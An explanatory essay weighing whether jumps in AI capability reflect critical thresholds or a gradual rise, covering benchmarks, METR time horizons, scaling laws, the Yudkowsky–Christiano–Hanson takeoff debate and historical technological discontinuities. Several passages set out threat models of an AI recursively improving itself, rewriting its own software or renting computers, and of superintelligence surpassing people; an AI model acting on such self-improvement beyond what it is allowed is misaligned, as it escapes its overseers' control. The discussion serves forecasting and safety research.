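# Whether AI capability jumps come from crossing a threshold or from a gradual rise with unknown limits

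## What is meant by a jump, a threshold and a ceiling

Developers of large AI models release a new one every few months, and sometimes the new model can do something its predecessor could not do at all. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how long it can go on.

Two OpenAI models give a plain case. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later, on September 3. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives results for Sol and a pre-release version of Astra on the same 68 open problems in mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he thought significant and hard from the hundreds of unsolved ones that Paul Erdős posed. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300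 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Sol solved none. Astra solved two, finding a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. Luck is a poor explanation, since over all of Epoch's attempts Astra solved one of these problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, never for more than $300.

There are three possible explanations for cases like this. The first is that something in the system or its development passed a critical threshold, a point in a smoothly changing quantity beyond which the system behaves differently. The second is that Astra improved on Sol by about as much as Sol improved on the model before it, two problems happened to be within Astra's reach but not Sol's, and the rise will continue towards an unknown limit. The third is that the rise is steady but will soon meet limits. Two scores are not enough to show which explanation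 is right, and the argument is harder to follow because people use "jump", "threshold" and "ceiling" to mean several different things.

### How developers train and score a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The developer trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. After trillions of words, the developer usually adds a stage in which the model attempts tasks such as programming and mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

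*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. *Loss* is the model's error in predicting text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is −log p. Developers average this over a large sample of text.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. A common form is L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and researchers estimate the constants from smaller training runs. The loss falls smoothly, by less and less, towards E, the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. So a developer can estimate a large model's loss before training it, but the formula doesn't predict which problems the model will solve. The dispute over emergent abilities (abilities that larger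 models have and that smaller models' scores did not predict) is about how the loss relates to the problems a model can solve. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting one into the other, so E can't be read as a limit on what models can do.

Researchers test AI models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Benchmarks are mostly meant to measure *capability*, which is what a system can do when someone uses it well, rather than what it usually does. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. Two measures are designed to stay useful for longer than any single benchmark.

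One is the *time horizon*, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed with colleagues at METR. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than a person needs. Success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. For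 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty.

The other is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how hard each one is, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the differences between scores matter rather than the scores themselves. Ten points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI can be a rapidly steepening curve on METR's chart. Whether progress looks gradual therefore depends partly on which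 measure is used.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

The most ambitious claim about the mechanism is that a smooth change in some underlying quantity can cause an abrupt change in what AI can do. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answers "Probably". It compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. It also concedes that nobody knows where such thresholds lie for AI or how near today's systems are to one. This makes the claim hard to test, because somebody would have to name the quantity and then show that systems behave differently above and below some value of it.

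A tool can cross a threshold of usefulness while improving gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of "half of a word processor", which is no use to a writer (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Such a tool can improve for years with nobody using it, then suddenly find a market. Gradual progress can also seem sudden when a program beats a rival. AlphaGo shocked the world when it defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, although researchers could afterwards plot the methods improving in the background. In both cases, the timing of the change depends on what customers need or how strong the champion is. People notice little change when the old product is nearly as good. AI Impacts points out that a new audio player mostly replaces a slightly worse one. Some AI abilities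 may now be below the threshold of usefulness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. That result is compatible with the designs getting better every month.

The pass mark of a test is another kind of threshold. Epoch counts an Erdős problem as solved only if the model produces, within the budget, a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check mathematics. An almost finished proof scores the same as no proof. A Lean proof can be very long. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The budget also affects the result. With larger budgets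 and altered set-ups, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems, and the successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384. The same model could not do these problems at $300 but could at $1,500, at least some of the time. For the time horizon, the pass mark is the success rate, and METR publishes one figure for 50% and another for 80%.

Companies and lawmakers also set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) describes a threshold that Anthropic set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. Crossing such a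 threshold obliges somebody to act, but the way models work need not change at exactly 10²⁵ operations or twice the old speed of research. People can also disagree about whether a company has crossed one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes remarks by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report on the company that autumn and thought it looked as if they had.

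Public discussion often fails to distinguish jumps, thresholds and ceilings. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI presented Astra as bringing humanity "to the threshold of AGI". The phrase specifies neither a quantity to measure nor an agreed value that counts as the threshold, so no measurement could show the claim to be wrong.

### Three ceilings

A test has a ceiling on the ability it can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its set of tasks because too few of the tasks were long enough to tell strong models apart. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks in November. This raises the ceiling without changing any model. Tests also have floors. Models of widely different ability get about the same score near 0% and near 100%. Four of the five models in Epoch's first run on the Erdős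 problems scored exactly zero, and that score does not show whether Sol was close to solving any of them.

A finished model has a ceiling on what it can do, and tests can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the best result so far. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best, through prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. A *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. Both affect scores a great deal. Live Science reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one supported by OpenAI's own features. In Epoch's test on 68 Erdős problems, which used over $220,000 of computing, Astra solved five. That proves it can solve those five, but the 172 failed attempts on the remaining problems are weaker evidence of its limits, because nobody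 knows whether it would have solved more with a better harness or a bigger budget.

Finally, there may be a ceiling on what AI can ever do. Astra's failures are weak evidence of one, because by October 29 somebody, with or without AI, had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The lack of a maximum score on the ECI is no evidence either way, since Epoch built the scale like that. If progress will one day level off, it should follow an S-shaped curve, and METR considered and rejected fitting such a curve to the time horizon to estimate its top. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates, and METR had seen no slowing that would narrow them. People who expect a ceiling soon usually mean a limit on present methods,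 which a new method could overcome.

### Two separate questions

In the table, "threshold" means a critical point in the mechanism, and "ceiling" means the limit on what AI can do, at least with present methods. Thresholds would affect the shape of the progress curve before it reaches the ceiling. Knowing whether progress passes through thresholds doesn't settle where the ceiling lies, or vice versa, so there are four possible positions.

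| | Ceiling near | Ceiling unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Abilities change abruptly, then level off soon afterwards | Abilities change abruptly, then keep growing to a point nobody can foresee |
| **Gradual** | Abilities grow steadily and flatten soon | Abilities grow steadily, with no flattening in the data so far |

The top left position has few advocates but is coherent. AI could begin to speed up AI research, and the resulting feedback loop could soon run out of new ideas or computing power. AI Impacts observes that feedback loops of this kind are common and very rarely run far enough to dominate anything.

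*If Anyone Builds It* belongs at the top right, but it says its main argument does not depend on thresholds. The argument requires only that AI keeps improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. A low enough ceiling would defeat the argument, while a gradual rise would only give people more time to respond.

### A jump and an acceleration

A *capability jump* is a gain between models much larger than the earlier trend gives for the same stretch of time. An *acceleration* is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Take an invented developer that releases a model every six months and has been gaining four points each time:

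| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 100 | 104 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 104 | 116 | 128 | 140 |

The first three scores are the same in every row, so when the third model comes out, nobody can tell from the scores which row applies. The forecasts for the fifth model differ by 16 points.

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. The third model gained 12 points, which used to take a year and a half. In computer chess, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Across all of technology, it had verified only around five jumps of more than about ten years. It leaves out steps up from zero, because any first success is worth infinitely many years of progress when the earlier trend was flat. That rule applies to the Erdős problems, where going from none to two is a real difference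 between Sol and Astra, but one that the benchmark can't measure in years. Calling it a jump in the strict sense would require a scale on which both models score above zero.

Anthropic's models show how hard it is to tell a step from a steeper slope in real data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Zvi quotes the central estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is an acceleration. He grants that with public models alone one could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in the pseudonymous forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, redraws the same chart with a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63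 times the old one, and finds that this fits quite well. This is one person's redrawing of a few points with large error bars. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little besides the chart to help them choose between the two lines.

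## The case for a critical threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a critical threshold in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that METR's time horizon has followed a roughly exponential curve for several years, but their case doesn't depend on the shape of the trend, because they argue that a smooth rise can still have abrupt effects. Their evidence that intelligence works this way comes mainly from human evolution, and most of the dispute is about whether that evidence applies to AI.

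### A chain reaction in numbers

Some who argue for a critical threshold compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split more atoms. Let k be the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. A single splitting leads on average to k in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below 1, the average total, including the first splitting, is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, although a real reaction stops when it runs out of fuel or blows itself apart.

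| k | Splittings in the 100th generation | In the 1,000th | Total over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 1.11 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | about 21,000 | no limit |

Reactions at k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 look much alike for the first hundred generations, but only the first eventually dies out. The total size of the reaction climbs steeply before k reaches 1, growing tenfold between 0.9 and 0.99, so someone who knows the formula can get some warning of this kind of threshold.

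*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how physicists under Enrico Fermi started the first man-made reaction with k above 1, in Chicago in December 1942. They stacked bricks of uranium and graphite and held the reaction down with a neutron-absorbing rod. Each time they pulled the rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new height, as expected for k below 1. After one more pull, of twelve inches, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level kept doubling every two minutes. By the time they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, the level had grown about 16,000-fold.

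The neutron level in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, a manageable rate, because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of the fragments rather than from the splitting itself. Without these late neutrons, the multiplication factor k would have been 0.9946, below the 1 needed to sustain the reaction, so the reaction couldn't grow faster than they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew all this beforehand because he understood the atoms, but someone who only added bricks and extrapolated the chart of neutron levels would not have known it.

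For AI, Yudkowsky's k is how much further improvement an AI can produce from each improvement it gains. He sketches three cases. If k is well below 1, returns shrink quickly. Suppose 1,000 units of work on itself give an AI a return of log(1,000), about 6.9 units. Adding those 6.9 units to the work raises the return by less than 0.01, so improvement soon stalls. If k is slightly above 1, AI develops as the world economy has, by steady compound growth. If k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, the result is what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Rounds would be short if the AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

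Yudkowsky says he uses the uranium pile as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. The pile shows that such thresholds exist in nature and what someone would have to measure to find one. There is no agreed way to measure k for AI, although METR and Anthropic have begun to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Where AI might have a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several possible thresholds in AI. One is adding a single missing component. Today's systems may lack the long-term memory and the ability to keep learning that humans have always had, and an AI might improve abruptly once somebody adds them.

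A jump could also occur because several components must all be good enough before the whole works. In an invented example, a project needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. An AI starts with a 10% success rate at each, and its developer raises them to 90% one at a time. The chance of finishing the project goes from 0.001% to 0.009%, 0.08%, 0.7%, 6.6% and finally 59%. Every step multiplies the chance by nine, but a customer would probably notice only the last one or two. The steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from a threshold of usefulness.

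The chain reaction best fits the last candidate, AI that can build better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual course, objects that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online exchange about Christiano's essay on the subject, Yudkowsky replies that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are also very close but lead to completely different outcomes. Christiano could be right that a mediocre stage comes first but wrong about how long it lasts. Its length depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the multiplication factor, k. At k = 1.01, growing 2.7-fold takes a hundred generations. That is over eight years if each generation takes a month of training and testing, or a little over three months if each takes a day of rewriting software.

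Sheer size is a weaker candidate. *If Anyone Builds It* raises the possibility that a model three or four times larger would be enough, but its figures make this less striking. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion, which is about five fourfold increases. A fourfold increase is clearly not special in itself, though one of those five might have been. AI Impacts adds the economic objection that developers would already have bought more hardware if it brought outsized gains, so no large gain should be left unused. This objection fails if a new algorithm suddenly makes hardware more valuable.

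Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that language and science, two very important thresholds for humans, are necessarily thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

### The chimpanzee and the human brain

Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but no extra organ for engineering. Brains in the human line grew gradually over millions of years, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradually adding more of roughly the same brain produced a huge difference in ability, and that the same can probably happen with AI.

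It is uncertain how much of the difference comes from size. The online supplement to the 2025 book emphasizes size more than upgrades. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought the difference was almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He argued that natural selection can change the size of organs quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a human, evolution would have done it much sooner.

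He argues indirectly that size still mattered. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better algorithms had let early humans do the same thinking with less brain, and further thinking had been of little use to them, brains should have shrunk, which would have freed energy for other uses. Brains grew, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worth having. Economists know of a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total. If AI is like this, better algorithms and more computing power multiply each other's effects. The threshold then has no fixed amount of computing power, because every improvement in the algorithms changes the amount needed.

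Some facts count against a simple link between brain size and ability. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could account for part of that.

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. Other species should also have caught up while our ancestors struggled with the later steps. He concedes that the named species are arbitrary markers, and that his impression of steady or slightly accelerating progress comes from brain sizes, tools and throat shapes, which are hard to put on one scale. Even if he is right, the argument rules out only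 sharply diminishing returns. Constant returns would also fit the record, and they don't require a threshold.

### Whether culture made the difference

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened over thousands of years as people accumulated and shared knowledge, so the comparison puts the difference in the wrong place. Individual humans are better than chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some video games. Chimpanzees lack symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves on. Vinding thinks early humans had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people now, but had nobody to learn it from. He calls the gap a "zero-to-one difference" because a species can go from no science to some science only once, and later progress is refinement.

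Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam in support, but Naam places the break at the point when humans evolved complex symbolic reasoning, which then made language, mathematics and science possible. Naam's account is closer to a change in the brain than Vinding's, and so closer to Yudkowsky's.

Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates the effect of culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad increase in an AI's abilities during training.) If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes over a billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, all that learning is lost when the individual dies. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, early humans improved smoothly, and the sudden gain came when they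 began passing on what they learned.

Pope argues that AI development has no such waste to eliminate. Developers train each model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, all of a model's predecessors together would have used only 11% as much computing as it did, so reusing that computing would make little difference. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap at a similar size. It is less decisive against the missing-component candidate, because Pope's estimate leaves out what a model works out while people are using it and then loses.

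Yudkowsky considered the culture argument in 2013 and was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge. But he doubted that humans are far past it. People still pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and each child starts again from nothing. AI systems could copy a complete skill, or a complete expert, in one go. He also argues that if accumulation had been a one-time gain, the printing press should have mattered less than speech and writing did, and he thinks it mattered more. He admits that going from no accumulation to a little might be worth more than going from a little to a lot, and he doesn't think that historical growth figures alone can settle the question.

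The culture explanation may also involve a threshold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that weighs both sides, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for ten learners on average, counting the first. At 95%, it lasts for twenty. This is 1/(1 − k) again, with the chance of a correct copy in place of k. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore have greatly increased how much knowledge a group kept. If so, the culture explanation is compatible with a human threshold and identifies where it was. The archaeological evidence on when culture began to accumulate bears on both accounts.

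*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope concludes too much from his explanation of the human case. Pope holds that once we understand that case and see that its mechanism is absent from AI, we have no reason to mention evolution in forecasts. The response objects that the same rule would exclude most historical comparisons. That seems right, but it leaves the human case as evidence that large leaps can happen, and as little evidence about when or whether AI will have one. Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do to AI research. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's last candidate.

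### Whether evolution was trying

Christiano's objection would hold even if the human leap happened entirely inside the brain. Natural selection didn't favor chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a very long time, until circumstances changed and selection favored them. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful. They should make such changes early, while the systems are still weak, and usefulness should then rise steadily.

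Yudkowsky replies that the human design was there to find, and that it matters little why evolution found it so late. A few genetic changes to a brain suited to chimpanzee life produced one that could handle chemistry and metallurgy, which no ancestor had needed. AI developers could find something similar. He also denies that a nearly complete version of an invention usually has nearly the same effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. No digital currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

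These are hand-picked cases, and AI Impacts' survey suggests that they are unusual, since it found only a handful of large jumps across all of technology. But they do show that steady effort doesn't guarantee steady results. Christiano's argument also assumes that developers won't overlook anything simple and powerful for long, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions this assumption. AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of all today's leading models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Most of a modern model also comes from training rather than direct design, and engineers can only train for what they can measure, so they may miss abilities for much the same reason that evolution did. An idea that arrives late could have a larger effect than if it had come early, because developers could immediately apply it with all the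 computing power they had built up in the meantime.

The post gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to AI. Christiano's argument requires both to be true. The post describes these estimates as very rough, and its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden change.

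Christiano did propose a test, which is whether the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will, and Yudkowsky expects that it won't. But economic growth depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on how capable it is. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow institutions would keep growth near its usual rate even while AI became very capable, so ordinary growth over the next few years would be compatible with both views.

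### Hanson and the single key insight

Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this dispute with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had, through many people's inventions that each made other inventions possible. Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull far ahead of everyone else by finding the right design and letting the AI improve itself.

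Hanson doubts that there is a single right design for intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and that most of the value is in the more specific ones. In his view, organisms and industries improve through many small changes, though academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. He reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture arose from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture.

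This is a good argument against a single missing component. It is a much weaker argument against the view that several components must all be good enough, because on that view several modest improvements would have an enormous combined result. Hanson's account does imply that no project is likely to get far ahead through one idea that its rivals lack.

The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson prefers to forecast from the record of similar events, because detailed stories about mechanisms make people overconfident. He counts about four transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each came with little warning. From these he forecast that another transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month, compared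 with roughly every fifteen years when Yudkowsky was writing. Although Hanson was on the gradual side of the debate, he expected an extreme acceleration that would spread through the whole economy.

Yudkowsky replies that people who forecast from similar past events disagree about which events are similar. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of computer chips and got a different forecast. Yudkowsky also argues that a trend can break when its causes change. People designed all the chips behind the past trend, and there is no reason to expect the same rate of improvement once AI designs them. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to so little data and leave a lot of room for error. This seriously weakens his own case, which depends most on the return on improvement, a quantity nobody can yet quantify.

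### How much depends on a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself with unprecedented speed, although their wider argument doesn't need a threshold. If people wait until AI is slightly better than they are at everything, most of the time to act may already be gone.

They add that smooth growth can have the same effect. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to form a visible colony, but only a few more hours to cover the dish.

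## The case for a gradual rise with no known ceiling

A new model can surprise people even if nothing in its development works like a chain reaction. Ability may rise a little at a time, and now and then a small gain may put a task within reach that no earlier model could do. People who see progress this way often add that nobody knows how far it can go. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The general ability of AI models rises through many small gains.
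2. The size of a gain doesn't reveal which new tasks it will make possible.
3. Nobody knows an upper limit on what AI can do.
4. So the failures of earlier models don't set a limit on what the next one will do.

Paul Christiano has long argued that progress is gradual, and he sees no ceiling nearby. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he said the present pace can't last indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence that that slowdown will occur in the next four years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

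The programmer Simon Willison reached this conclusion after misjudging what models could do. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recounts reassuring an audience in September that designing a fun game still seemed to be "a uniquely human pursuit". In October he told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game a lot more fun, and it did.

### Why progress might be gradual

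Christiano set out his general case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been nearly as impressive. Anything that transforms the world should therefore have useful forerunners. Britain's economic output, for instance, rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction is useless as a bomb, so no nearly-as-good version could have come first.

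He also thinks that investment makes progress more gradual. When few people work on a problem, a newcomer can find a large improvement that everyone else has missed. He argues that AlphaGo's success at Go was sudden because too few people had been trying to build strong Go programs to make the intermediate improvements. If investors put trillions of dollars into AI, he expects far fewer such surprises.

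On at least one measure, the early language models fit Christiano's account. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers use to test how well a model predicts words. But even Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, gave about a one-in-three chance to a sudden takeoff.

### How often technologies have jumped

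Christiano's case relies on the history of technology, which AI Impacts (2019) surveyed. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. For the cases they studied, they picked a measure such as travel speed and looked for jumps. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equaled at least 100 years.

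AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large one. The researchers counted 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large. Partway through the work, they had verified only about five.

AI Impacts found at least seven jumps in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the past rate, including two that equaled more than a hundred. But it found that penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

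Some of the 39 large jumps are doubtful, because an irregular trend makes it hard to say what people should have expected. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted only the events that clearly broke with the past and equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and found ten in 37 trends. She would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three entries on AI Impacts' list.

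Even ten in 37 probably overstates how common such events are, since the researchers chose trends they thought might contain a large jump. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' own figure of 32% of trends. Both figures cover the whole history of a technology, so the chance of a large jump in any given year is much lower.

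The survey is hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a ten-year jump improves it by about 10%. If it doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold improvement, and a hundred-year jump multiplies performance by about 10³⁰. In a field that moves this fast, a jump of one or two years could matter a great deal, but the survey's categories start at ten years. The survey is good evidence that AI won't jump a century ahead of its trend, but weak evidence about smaller jumps. AI Impacts itself found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, though it considers the question open.

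### Why a steady rise can feel like a jump

Chess is a good test case because players' strength has a numerical scale, called Elo. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as one and a draw as half. Equal players each expect 50%, and an expected score of 90% requires a lead of about 382 points. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points every year on a grandmaster who neither improves nor declines:

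| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster's expected score | 99% | 97% | 90% | 68% | 34% | 11% | 3% | 1% |

The program gains 250 rating points every five years. In the first five years, the grandmaster's expected score against it falls by two percentage points, which he might not notice. Between years 15 and 20, it falls by 34 percentage points, and he goes from favourite to underdog.

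Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, used chess in an essay to argue that machines can improve steadily yet match humans suddenly. Chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years, he wrote, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of his games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later. These figures are inconsistent, because going from an expected score of 90% to one of 10% takes about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would still be 34%. To reverse the scores in ten years, the programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year.

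AI Impacts found a five-year jump in computer chess in 2007, which would account for most of the difference if the two sets of ratings are comparable. So if Jones has the dates right, part of the reversal may have come from a real jump. His general point doesn't depend on this, because 15 years is still a small part of the time programs took to go from hopeless to unbeatable.

Jones saw a faster change at his job. One December, AI models began answering some of the questions that new colleagues used to ask him. Six months later, he was getting 80% fewer questions from them.

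Willison describes three such changes, which he calls inflection points, in a year of using coding agents (AI systems that write and run code themselves). The first came in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. Until then, he had to correct the agents so often that they didn't clearly save him time, but with these models their work was usually right.

A modest gain in an AI agent's reliability can abruptly change whether people use it. In a hypothetical example, a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and repairing a failure takes another 80. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, using it takes 68 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. The average falls to 60 minutes at a 50% success rate and 36 minutes at 80%. As the agent gradually improves, a programmer trying to save time would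 switch from never using it to always using it once its success rate passes 50%.

Willison's second inflection point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could solve a problem by brute force if he gave it a goal and the right tools. When he asked for help with a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a server to log what the browser was doing. The timing depended partly on release decisions. Anthropic had announced a closely related model, Claude Mythos, in April but considered it too dangerous to release, so the public waited about two months for an improvement that already existed and then got it all at once.

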